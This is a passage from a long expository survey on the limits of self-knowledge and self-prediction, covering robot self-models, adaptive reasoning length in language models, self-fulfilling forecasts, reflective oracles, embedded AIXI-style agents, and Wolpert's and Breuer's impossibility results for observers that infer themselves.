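A system can also choose questions about itself. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a robot that worked out the shape of its own body by experiment. It had four legs and eight motorised joints, and its program had information about the parts but not how they fitted together. The robot made an arbitrary movement, recorded how its body tilted, and produced 15 rival models of itself that might explain the result. It then searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed most, carried it out, and used the result to improve the models.

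After 16 rounds, the robot used its best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk. Its self-models were more accurate on average than those it produced from the same number of random movements.

The robot chose movements by how much its models disagreed, which took less computation than calculating the value of information, and it stopped after a fixed number of rounds. But the models might disagree most about a detail that makes no difference to walking, and if all 15 share a mistake, the rule gives the robot no reason to choose a movement that would expose it. The robot also has to find out by observation that it has lost part of a leg, because Kleene's construction can give a program its own text but not information about damage to a robot's body.

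Later robots have built much more detailed self-models, often without choosing their experiments so carefully. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University had a robot arm move freely in front of five cameras for around three hours. It learned a model that predicted which parts of the surrounding space its body would occupy, with an error of about 1% of the workspace. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson reported robots that learned to simulate themselves from brief videos of their own movements and used the simulation to detect and recover from damage. The same year, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues at MIT trained a system on video of robots carrying out random commands. With a single camera, the system could then control several kinds of robot, including soft ones that are hard to model by hand.

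Random movement makes sense when a learning program can easily make thousands of movements. Choosing each movement carefully is more useful when a robot can make only a few, for example because it is damaged and another fall might break it.

### Language models that choose how long to reason

Language models, which are programs trained to produce text, often write out long reasoning before they answer. Each piece of text takes time and money to produce, so a model faces the same choice as the robot with its camera. One way to train a model to make this choice is to reward correct answers and penalize longer reasoning.

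In 2025 Jiajie Zhang and colleagues described a related method called AdaptThink. It trains a model to begin each answer either with a chain of reasoning or with the solution itself, and rewards it for skipping the reasoning as long as overall accuracy does not fall. On three sets of mathematics problems, the method cut the average length of a small model's answers by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The model had 1.5 billion parameters. Its average answer fell from 978 to 480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on school-level word problems, and from 12,073 to 6,679 on hard competition problems, so it still wrote far more when the problems were difficult.

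Also in 2025, Cheng Qian and colleagues studied how models choose between answering from memory and looking for information. They found that models often used tools for things they could have worked out without them. In a project called SMART, they trained models on examples that marked which steps of a task needed a tool, such as a web search or a question to the user, and explained why. These models used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better.

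In both projects, the model learns a policy during training and applies it with little extra computation, much like Icard's monitor. The policy can work even if the model cannot accurately report how sure it is. It also depends on the problems used in training, so the model may stop too early when a problem looks easier than it is, or search too much when it looks harder.

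## Predicting one's own behaviour

To work out what a question is worth, the blocks robot needs a probability for each conclusion it might reach. It could also try to predict exactly which conclusion it will reach and what it will then do. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine can predict all its own future states. He assumed that the machine never makes mistakes and that the deterministic laws of classical physics govern everything, including the machine.

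Popper gave three arguments. One compares the machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. A machine that describes everything it does must also describe its describing, so it never catches up. Another uses Gödel's theorem to argue that the machine cannot always predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then have. The third is that telling the machine its exact present state changes that state, so the information is already out of date.

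The argument from Gödel is weak. As the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers pointed out in 2010, an engineer could make the machine print an error message whenever anybody asks it a mathematical question, and the machine could easily predict that message. The other two arguments are better, and Wolpert's proof that a computer always finishes simulating itself and its surroundings too late supports them. But those two arguments rule out only complete predictions, so the robot may still be able to predict that it will be at its charging point at midnight. Later writers therefore looked for a single event that a system cannot predict, however much it knows.

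### Telling people what they will do

In 1960 Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, argued that a person who has yet to make a choice is not bound to accept any prediction of it. Suppose that a scientist can examine every part of a person's brain and calculate what it will do next, and that any change in what the person believes changes the brain. A prediction that the scientist writes down and hides may be perfectly accurate. But if the person reads and believes it, their brain is no longer in the state the scientist examined, so the prediction may be wrong. The scientist could allow for this and look for a prediction that will be true if the person believes it. Even then, the prediction may be false if the person doesn't believe it, so they make no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay took this to show that people can choose freely even if their brains are deterministic.

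Peter Landsberg and D. A. Evans replied in 1970 by writing the problem as an equation. If showing somebody the prediction P leads them to do f(P), a correct prediction must satisfy P = f(P). Whether the equation has a solution depends on f. It has none for a person who always does the opposite of what is predicted, but the same is true of the contrary machine, so this kind of unpredictability doesn't show that anyone has free will.

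Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a contrarian can defeat a prediction without being told what it is. If the contrarian has the same information as the predictor and can calculate just as well, he can work out what the predictor will predict and do something else. Critics including David Lewis and I. J. Good replied that the result then depends on who calculates faster. We can avoid this by requiring the predictor to announce the prediction at one o'clock and having the contrarian act at two, so that he has an hour to react however fast the predictor calculates.

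### Prediction from outside and from inside

Scriven concluded that the information both of them have does not settle what the contrarian will do. Rummens and Cuypers show why this is a mistake. In a deterministic world, the state of things at the start fixes both the forecast P, which is a mark on a piece of paper, and the action A. They compare two forecasters:

- A forecaster outside the world makes a forecast P*, which is not an event in that world. The laws fix P and A, and the forecaster is free to set P* equal to A. There are three unknowns and three equations, and a solution always exists.
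- A forecaster inside the world produces P itself. The laws have already fixed P and A, and a correct forecast also requires P = A. There are now three equations for only two unknowns, so there may be no solution.

Suppose the forecaster inside prints 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer. When it faces the contrary machine, it prints 0 and the machine prints 1. Anyone who knows how the two devices work can foresee this, including the forecaster. But the forecaster cannot use this to print a correct forecast, because if it printed 1, the machine would print 0.

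The contrary machine could not do the opposite of what a forecaster outside its world predicts, because that forecast always matches what the machine does.

Every forecaster we know of is inside the world, yet many of their forecasts are correct. Astronomers' computers exert a tiny gravitational pull on Jupiter, but astronomers can ignore it when they calculate the planet's orbit. A system that forecasts itself usually can't assume that its forecast has so little effect. It could store the forecast in memory that its decisions never draw on, much like the sealed envelope, but then it couldn't use the forecast to decide anything.

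Jenann Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, adds that determinism doesn't imply that anyone inside the world could have Laplace's information. In Newton's physics, no list of past events fixes a future one, because something that isn't on the list, such as a comet, might interfere. The forecaster also has to know that the list is complete, which observation can't establish. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, and light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach us. A flare that left the Sun a minute ago could disturb an instrument on Earth seven minutes from now, but nobody here can know about it yet.

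Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the paradox does not come from missing information, and gives an example where none is missing. Five dominoes stand in a row, and the first is about to fall. A heavy block can go in either of two slots. In one slot it props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. The forecaster knows all this, but has to announce the forecast by moving the block. Putting it in the slot that props up the domino means "it will fall", and putting it in the other slot means "it will stand", so either forecast is wrong.

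If we ignore what the slots mean, the forecaster has to prop up the domino and have it fall anyway, or leave it unsupported and have it stand. Nobody would expect either to be possible. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to falsify it, and that it has no implications for determinism.

This seems right about determinism. Ismael would probably accept much of it, since the second half of her argument is that a prediction can interfere with the event it predicts. But the conclusion matters more for self-prediction than Syrakos's "merely" suggests. A forecaster can refuse to play the game with the dominoes, but it is harder for people to stop forecasts about themselves from affecting what they do. They can prove a forecast wrong without trying to. Someone on a diet who is sure of resisting the cake may leave it on the table and eat it,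 while someone who expects to give in may put it away and resist.

### Forecasts that stay true when published

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in what people do.

Suppose that a town publishes a forecast of the share of its residents who will go to the beach on a public holiday. If people expected an empty beach, 80% of them would go, but the prospect of a crowd puts some of them off. If the forecast is p, the share who actually go is:

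share = 0.8 − p/2

If the town publishes a forecast that 80% of residents will go, only 40% do, and if it publishes 40%, 60% do. A published forecast p is correct only if p = 0.8 − p/2, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p is about 0.53, or 53%.

The general proof starts with f(p), the share of people who act when the forecast is p. Because f(p) is a share, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. If f has no jumps, f(p) must therefore equal p for some p from 0 to 1. That value, called a fixed point, is a correct public forecast. When a forecast contains several numbers that affect one another, such as a price and a quantity, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

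The condition about jumps is essential. Suppose that everybody stays at home if the forecast is 0.5 or more and everybody goes if it is lower. Then no forecast is correct, and the town behaves like the contrary machine. Real towns always have small jumps, because the number of people who go is a whole number. But in a town of 10,000, one person changes the share by only 0.0001, so a forecast can be very nearly right if residents differ in how easily a crowd puts them off.

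The proof also doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. In the beach example, the town could publish a forecast each holiday and use the share of people who went as the next forecast. Starting from 0.8, the forecasts would be 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, with each error half the size of the one before. But if the share who go is 1 − p, the same method alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

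Some situations have more than one correct forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it will fail and withdraw their money. Suppose that when the forecast share of customers withdrawing is p, the actual share is 3p² − 2p³. A forecast of 0.4 leads to about 0.35 withdrawing, and a forecast of 0.6 leads to about 0.65. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are exactly right, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer 0, the forecast that saves the bank.

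When only one person is deciding whether to go to the beach, the share who go can only be 0 or 1, so it can't vary continuously. But if the person can decide at random, p can be the probability of going, and the equation for the contrary machine, p = 1 − p, then has the solution p = 1/2.

### Oracles for programs that ask about themselves

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this idea to define a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary source that programs can consult for answers they could not calculate. For example, a halting oracle could answer whether any ordinary program stops. But it could not answer this for every program that consults it, because such a program could look up the answer about itself and then do the opposite. Those programs would need a second oracle, programs that consult the second would need a third,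 and so on. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

The programs can toss coins, so their output may be random. Each question names a program, an input, one of its possible outputs and a number q, and asks whether the program produces that output with a probability greater than q. For a program that always finishes, the rule is:

| True probability of the output | The oracle's answer |
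|---|---|
| Greater than q | Always yes |
| Less than q | Always no |
| Exactly q | Yes or no, at random |

In the last case, the oracle may say yes with any probability from 0 to 1.

Suppose a program prints either "left" or "right". It obtains its own text by Kleene's method and queries the oracle on whether it will print "left" with probability greater than one half. It prints "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, the program prints "left" with probability 1 − y.

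1. If 1 − y is greater than one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then y = 1, and the program never prints "left", which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − y is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then y = 0, and the program always prints "left", which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − y is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, and it has to say yes half the time.

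The oracle is right about the odds, but it doesn't predict which word the program will print on a particular occasion.

A program can use the oracle to find any such probability to any precision. It checks whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and if so, whether it is greater than 3/4, and so on, halving the range each time. It never has to run the program being predicted. This is useful when two programs try to predict each other, because if each ran the other, neither would finish.

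Some programs never produce an output. The oracle then assigns the missing probability to one or more of the possible outputs. It could therefore give the same answers about a program that runs forever as about one that prints "left", so it does not solve the halting problem.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend these oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. They prove that such oracles exist by using a fixed-point theorem, much as Simon used one for elections. No program can work as a reflective oracle, but some of these oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's answers so that they approach the right ones, although nobody can tell at any stage how close they are.

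### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers only environments that a program can compute. No program can carry out AIXI's own calculations, so none of those environments contains AIXI. Reflective oracles make it possible to repair this gap. AIXI also leaves itself out of the world because each of its hypotheses takes its actions as given and predicts what it will perceive next. None of them describes where those actions come from, so AIXI cannot consider that a falling rock might damage the machinery that chooses them.

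A simple repair is to treat actions and perceptions as one sequence and look for programs that could generate all of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call an agent that does this joint AIXI. They test it on an environment that only copies the agent's actions, so that it perceives a 0 after choosing 0 and a 1 after choosing 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this simple pattern.

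It is unclear how much this failure matters, because no program can generate those sequences and joint AIXI might never choose one of them itself. Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities to add up to one also partly remedies the failure. Without rescaling, they add up to less than one because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. With rescaling, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps producing perceptions, whatever actions the agent takes.

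Elliot Catt and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with Self-AIXI. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. AIXI plans all its future actions, whereas Self-AIXI chooses only the best current action, assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. A chess player could similarly choose the move that leads to the best result given how they usually play. That move is a little better than the player's habits, and it becomes part of the record from which they predict their future moves, so the play they predict gets slightly better too. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

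One assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Researchers call this kind of requirement a grain of truth, because an agent cannot learn a truth to which it initially gave zero probability. The requirement is hard to satisfy because adding the agent's policy to its list of hypotheses changes its beliefs, which may change its best policy, and the new policy may not be on the list. We need a list that already contains the best policy for an agent with that list, which is another fixed point.

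Wyeth and colleagues construct a list of every policy that a program with access to a given reflective oracle could carry out. They prove that the list includes a version of Self-AIXI that uses this same list, even if the environment consults the same oracle. They also show that agents with such lists can learn to predict one another. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the players care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time. This doesn't contradict earlier theorems that had seemed to rule out such results, because those theorems assumed that the players' lists always contain suitable policies that don't involve chance.

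Catt also assumes that an agent's expected future play doesn't fall much further short of the best possible play after an unusual action than after a typical one. Meulemans and colleagues show that this is false for the most natural general-purpose beliefs, which favour simpler programs as AIXI's do. They avoid the assumption by having the agent plan further and further ahead as time passes.

The embedded agents also differ from Self-AIXI in using a single set of hypotheses, each describing a whole universe that includes the agent. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about everything else. This affects how it plays against a copy of itself. Suppose that two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player will make the same choice expects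 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from not cooperating, so it cooperates. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's, and not cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can give these agents a grain of truth, and propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a single forecast, a weighted average over all programs that can consult the inductor. It ignores programs that never produce an output instead of inventing outputs for them. But all agents have to start with the same beliefs, and each agent can consult the inductor only a limited number of times before an action, so the agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

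An agent can predict its own behaviour correctly and still act badly. For example, it may wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic. It then never changes, so its forecasts of its own actions are perfect and it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can make almost any fixed way of behaving seem best to the agent.

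None of these ideal agents could run on a real computer. Even the limit-computable versions need unlimited time and memory, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. They are unsure how the theory applies to an agent that improves its own program, since an agent with unlimited computing power has little to gain from a faster one. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players consult the same oracle, though it is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself. A program can carry out logical induction, but the guarantees are weaker and hold only in the long run.

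Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another is a practical counterpart to their inductor. The network produces each forecast after a fixed amount of computation, so it cannot get stuck in an endless series of predictions about predictions. But its training doesn't guarantee that its forecasts about itself will still be right once it acts on them.

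### Predicting a choice while making it

All these agents assign probabilities to their own actions while deciding what to do. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that this is impossible, or as he put it, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had made a similar claim in 1977.

Levi's main argument starts with an agent that is certain it will choose rationally, knows what it wants and believes, and accepts everything that follows from these. It can work out which options are best, so it is certain that it will not take any of the others. But if it is certain that it will not take an option, it no longer regards that option as open. Only the best options are left, so advising the agent to choose the best is pointless. An agent that is deliberating must therefore not predict what it will do, and Levi held that it must not assign probabilities to its possible choices either.

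A related argument is about betting. Philosophers often measure how probable people think something is by the bets they would accept. If Anna thinks there is a 30% chance that she will order tea, she should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if she does. But having the ticket gives her a reason to order tea. She might pay 90 cents for it and then order tea to collect the dollar, so the price doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to order tea before anyone offered her the bet.

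Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, among others, have replied that this is only a problem with using bets as a measure. The same problem arises with other people's actions. If I bet that a friend will finish a marathon, I may start helping her train, but I could still have had an opinion about her chances before the bet.

Levi's main argument works only if the agent has finished its calculations. Lipman's agent doesn't know whether a 500-digit number is prime. It can be certain that it will eventually choose the better option, but it doesn't yet know which option that is. Until it has done the calculation, it can reasonably assign a probability to choosing each one. Levi's conclusion therefore fits an ideal reasoner much better than it fits a person or a robot.

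James Joyce replied in 2002 that agents can have beliefs about what they are about to choose, because such beliefs help to make themselves true. Ismael explains this with a machine that answers questions on a display. If somebody asks it, "Is the answer that is about to appear on your display 'no'?", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. But if the question is "What is the answer that is about to appear on your display?", every answer is correct, so the machine can choose the one with the best effects. "What will I decide?" is like the second question, since whatever I decide will be the right answer. On this view, a decision is a prediction that makes itself true, and I am not obliged by evidence about my past behaviour to decide one way or the other. That evidence still matters for predicting whether I will carry out the decision. Someone who has often slept through the alarm can decide to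 get up at six and still doubt that they will.

Some decisions seem to require probabilities for one's own actions. In a 1978 example from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death's appointment book is almost always right about where people will be. The more confident the man is that he will go to Aleppo, the more he should expect Death to be there, and the better staying seems. If he then becomes confident that he will stay, Aleppo seems safer. His opinion can settle only when he gives himself an even chance of going to either city, because the two then seem equally dangerous. This is the same fixed point as for the program that queries the oracle about itself.

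This reasoning belongs to causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about. Levi objected to the theory because it needs such probabilities. He preferred to ask only how likely Death is to be in Aleppo if the man goes there, which doesn't require a probability that the man will go. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues also use conditional probabilities, but they calculate them from a forecast that includes their own actions. The calculation divides by the probability of the action, so it works only if every available action has a probability above zero.

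The blocks robot could predict what it will report and still have to choose what to report. If it has reported the white block in 70 of the last 100 similar cases, it can reasonably expect to do so again with a probability of about 0.7, and it can use that figure to plan. But the figure is not evidence about where the striped block is, so it gives the robot no reason to report the white block this time.

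## Observing oneself from the inside

A robot can use a record of its last hundred reports to predict the next one. To make that record, the robot had to observe itself. A system that observes itself is part of what it observes, which limits what it can find out, even if its instruments are perfect.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) studies these limits with a model that leaves out almost everything about an observer. In this model, an inference device is anything that somebody sets up with a question and that ends with a conclusion of "yes" or "no", such as a person reading a thermometer, a computer that forecasts the weather, or the blocks robot with its camera.

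The device is a physical thing, so the history of the world settles both which question it gets and what it concludes. Let u be one possible history of the whole universe, from beginning to end. The setup function, X(u), gives the question in that history, and the conclusion function, Y(u), gives the answer. Let Γ(u) be the fact we are interested in, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if it meets this condition:

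for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ

Suppose that only four histories are possible.

| World | Weather | Setup | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | "Is it raining?" | Yes |
| 2 | Rain | "Is it dry?" | No |
| 3 | Dry | "Is it raining?" | No |
| 4 | Dry | "Is it dry?" | Yes |

If somebody sets the device to "Is it raining?", the world is 1 or 3, and the device is right in both. If somebody sets it to "Is it dry?", the world is 2 or 4, and the device is right in both of those too. The device therefore infers the weather.

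To infer its own conclusion, the device would need one setup for "Is your answer 'yes'?" and another for "Is your answer 'no'?" Either answer to the first question is correct, but neither answer to the second is, so the second setup cannot exist. If the device answers "yes" to the second question, its answer is not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", its answer is "no", so it should have answered "yes". Ismael's machine with a display has the same problem. Adding more worlds to the table cannot help, because in every row the correct conclusion is the opposite of the one the device reaches.

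The same problem can arise when we ask the robot about something other than itself. Suppose that a lamp lights at noon if the robot concludes "yes" at eleven, and stays dark if it concludes "no". The robot cannot correctly answer "Will the lamp be dark at noon?", because concluding "yes" lights the lamp and concluding "no" leaves it dark. Giving the robot a note with the answer does not help, because the note can be correct only if the robot concludes the opposite.

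Wolpert shows that the lamp is unnecessary if the universe obeys the deterministic laws of classical physics. Take all the states of the universe at eleven in which the robot is concluding "yes", and use the laws to work out which states they lead to at noon. Then ask the robot whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. It will be outside exactly when the robot concludes "no". (This works only if two different states never lead to the same later state, which is true in classical mechanics.)

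Wolpert takes this to show that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense. Even a deterministic universe could not contain an intelligence that reliably predicted everything about that universe's future. Neither unlimited computing power nor faster-than-light signals would change this.

The definition of an inference device covers observation, prediction and memory because it doesn't specify when events happen. In an observation, somebody sets the question, the weather occurs, and the device answers. In a prediction, the answer comes before the weather. In a memory, the weather comes first, then the question and the answer. Each case has its own version of the impossible question. For example, in a deterministic universe, yesterday's state already settled what the robot will answer today, so we can ask the robot whether that state was one that leads it to answer "no" now. The robot would get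 this wrong even with a perfect recording of yesterday.

### Devices that infer one another

Another device may be able to infer what this one cannot. A user who reads "yes" on the robot's display at eleven can correctly tell whether the lamp will be dark at noon. Wolpert proves that for every fact with at least two possible values, we can define a device that infers it. But building the second device into the first does not produce a device that can infer everything. The two devices, together with whatever chooses between them, form one larger device with one conclusion, and there is a question that this larger device cannot answer either.

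Two devices cannot infer each other if we can set up each of them independently of the other. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates this with Bob and Alice. We ask Bob, "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?" and Alice, "Is Bob's answer 'no'?" Bob is right only if the two answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so at least one of them is wrong, however clever they are. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer all the others.

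The problem depends on setting up the two devices independently. Suppose instead that a single switch sets both to report whether the other's answer is "yes", or both to report whether it is "no". The two questions that caused the problem then never occur together, and both devices can be right by giving the same answer when the question is about "yes" and different answers when it is about "no".

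### How demanding the definition is

The definition requires that a device be able to answer every question about a fact's value and be right in every history with the appropriate setup. Wolpert calls this a worst-case definition. A weather forecaster who is right 99 times out of 100 does not infer the weather in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a device is generally bad at observing itself.

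The limit also applies only to the conclusion the device is now reaching. If the robot concludes "yes" at eleven and stores this, then a minute later it can correctly answer "Was your answer at eleven 'no'?" In Wolpert's model, the two conclusions belong to different devices, even though the same hardware produces both. As with dated beliefs in active logic, the robot can know all its earlier conclusions and still be unable to answer one question about the one it is now reaching.

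In another way the definition is very undemanding, because a device can meet it by being right by accident. Suppose we add a second device to the four worlds above. Its setup is the weather, and it concludes "yes" whenever somebody has asked the first device "Is it raining?" In the rain, its conclusion always matches the first device's, so it correctly answers "Did the first device conclude 'yes'?" In dry weather, its conclusion is always the opposite, so it correctly answers "Did the first device conclude 'no'?" By the definition, it therefore infers the first device's conclusion. But nobody has asked it anything, and we would hardly say that it knows what the first device concluded.

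This strengthens the impossibility results, since a device cannot infer its own conclusion even by accident. But the positive results are weaker, because a device that infers a given fact may be impossible to build and may not understand the question.

In a later paper, Wolpert adds conditions to turn inference into a theory of knowledge. Under some standard theories, a rock on the moon could count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on whether it is. Wolpert excludes the rock because it cannot answer questions about what it knows. He also drops the assumption that a system knows everything that follows from what it knows. For example, someone can know the product of two huge primes without knowing the primes.

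### States that look the same from inside

Wolpert's limit comes from a question that reverses the answer. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) found another limit, which arises because the observer is only part of what it measures. He proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or by chance.

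*Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* (Mayburov, 2002) explains the argument in terms of a mapping. An observer has to register whatever it finds out in its own state, for example in the position of a pointer or a pattern in memory. A measurement therefore maps states of the whole system to states of the observer. The restricted state is what remains of a state of the whole system when we ignore everything except the observer. If two states of the whole system have the same restricted state, the observer is in the same condition in both and cannot register the difference. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) notes that at least one such pair always exists, because the whole system can vary in more ways than the observer can.

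Suppose the robot's memory is a single bit and the rest of the world is a coin. The whole system has four states, since the memory can be 0 or 1 and the coin can show heads or tails. The robot writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. As long as its camera works, the memory matches the coin, so only two of the four states occur. If the camera fails, the memory may be 0 while the coin shows heads. The robot is then in the same state as if the coin showed tails, so it cannot notice the mistake.

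The argument assumes that the observer records everything it finds out in its own state, that this state does not determine the state of everything else, and that the observer records the whole system as it is now, not as it was earlier. The last assumption matters because the robot can sometimes hold a complete record of an earlier state of the whole system, including its own. If its memory was certainly 0 at ten o'clock, the whole system had only two possible states then, and one bit is enough to record afterwards which of them it was in. Wolpert's self-simulating computer used the same method when it only counted.

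Breuer's argument does not show that observers cannot measure their own states, although the title suggests this. If an observer cannot tell two states of the whole system apart, the observer's own state is the same in both. The two differ in the rest of the system, or in how the rest is related to the observer. Breuer's own corollary is about this relation. It states that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and something outside them.

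The theorem does limit self-knowledge if we count less of the robot as the observer. Svozil argues in *Physical Unknowables* that when information passes both ways between observer and object, the division between them is purely a convention. We can therefore count only the robot's memory as the observer, and treat the arm, battery and camera as part of what it observes. The memory then cannot distinguish all the robot's present states. This is the same limit on complete records described earlier, and the robot can still store its battery charge and arm position as precisely as it needs to.

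Observing something can also change it. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, builds a diagonal argument on the assumption that every measurement changes the result it was meant to find. Like swapping 0 and 1, such a change has no fixed point. Svozil says that the disturbance can in principle be as small as we like in classical physics, but that in quantum mechanics the observer and the object must exchange at least one quantum. Svozil's assumption is too strong for ordinary digital memory, where a program can read a stored digit a thousand times without altering it, although it needs space to store each copy.

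Another diagonal argument is about reliability. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts asks whether an observer that perfectly observes some property of itself can also perfectly observe that it does so. Aerts requires that such an observer could switch to a state in which it gives the opposite answers. If asked in that state whether it observes perfectly, it would have to answer "no". But Aerts argues that if "no" is correct, the observation was perfect, so the answer should have been "yes".

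The last step seems doubtful, because Aerts defines a perfect observer as one who would be right in every state, and a single correct answer does not establish that. Aerts's more modest conclusion is easier to accept. Real observers can be right about many things with high probability, but they have to use their powers of observation to check those same powers. A second observer can check the first but would also need to be checked.

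### Testing a black box

Breuer's argument is about what an observer can register at one moment, but a system might learn more by testing itself repeatedly. In 1956 Edward Moore (not the Moore of autoepistemic logic or of Moore's paradox) studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from outside, by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and the experimenter tries to work out which one it started in.

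It is sometimes impossible to find out what state a machine started in, even with a full diagram of the machine. For example, suppose a box hides two bits. Pressing button A lights a lamp if the first bit is 1, and pressing button B lights it if the second bit is 1. Pressing either button also sets both bits to 0. An experimenter can find out either bit but not both, because the first press erases the other bit. With two boxes in the same state, the experimenter could find out both bits by pressing A on one box and B on the other.

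For some other machines, one short experiment is enough to identify the starting state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example with three states and two possible inputs, a and b. After the inputs a, a, b, the machine's outputs are 0011, 0100 or 1000, depending on which state it started in.

Moore's second theorem is about the machine's design. However many tests an experimenter has carried out, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in a later test. Suppose somebody has pressed a button on a box 1,000 times and a lamp has lit every time. The box may contain only a lamp and a wire, or it may also contain a counter that disconnects the lamp after the thousandth press. Pressing the button another 1,000 times would rule out that counter, but not one set to 2,000.

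The theorem assumes that the experimenter has no other information about what is inside. Suppose instead that the experimenter knows the box has at most n internal states, and has plenty of copies that all start in the same state. Two such boxes that respond alike to every series of up to 2n inputs will always respond alike, so a finite number of tests can show how the box responds to any series of inputs. A box with ten states, for example, has too few to count to 1,000. But the experimenter cannot learn by pressing buttons that the box has only ten states, so somebody has to supply that information or open the box.

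### Counting the bits a system can reach

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) extends this kind of result to systems that examine themselves. It covers any finite physical system, S, and its environment, separated by a boundary that lets through a limited number of bits. To get meaningful information from those bits, the system needs a standard to compare them with, as a person needs a metre stick to measure a length. The standard is itself physical, and physicists call it a quantum reference frame.

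Let Q be one of the system's reference frames, together with the machinery that applies it. Their Theorem 1 has four clauses:

1. S cannot use Q to find out how many parts Q has, how many bits Q reads, or everything about how Q's outputs depend on its inputs.
2. S cannot use Q to find out these things about any other reference frame in S.
3. S cannot use Q to find out the size or the full behaviour of a reference frame in any other system.
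4. One component of S cannot find them out about a reference frame in another component.

Fields and colleagues prove the first clause by counting bits. Suppose that Q reads m bits and has M two-state parts. In any interesting case, Q has more parts than bits to read (M > m). They conclude that Q cannot reach enough bits to count its own parts. They add that specifying how many bits Q reads requires knowing how it is built, and that specifying its full behaviour requires knowing how many bits it reads. For the other clauses, they argue that Q cannot access all the bits that another reference frame reads, and that the inside of another system is on the far side of a boundary.

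Counting parts takes fewer bits than this proof suggests. If Q has 100 parts and reads 8 bits, those 8 bits are more than enough to write the number 100. Q might also count its parts by reading a few at a time. The comparison of m with M shows only that a single reading cannot list the state of every part, which is much the same as Breuer's result.

Fields and colleagues give a better argument, which holds even if tests are repeated, when they derive their theorem for classical systems from Moore's. If the robot has only its own test results to go on, it can examine its camera a thousand times and still not rule out a fault that will appear the next time. Adding a second component to monitor the first does not solve the problem, because the monitor also has only a finite number of results. One of their corollaries is that any system's model is incomplete, in that the system can receive inputs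 the model does not predict, however many layers of monitoring it has.

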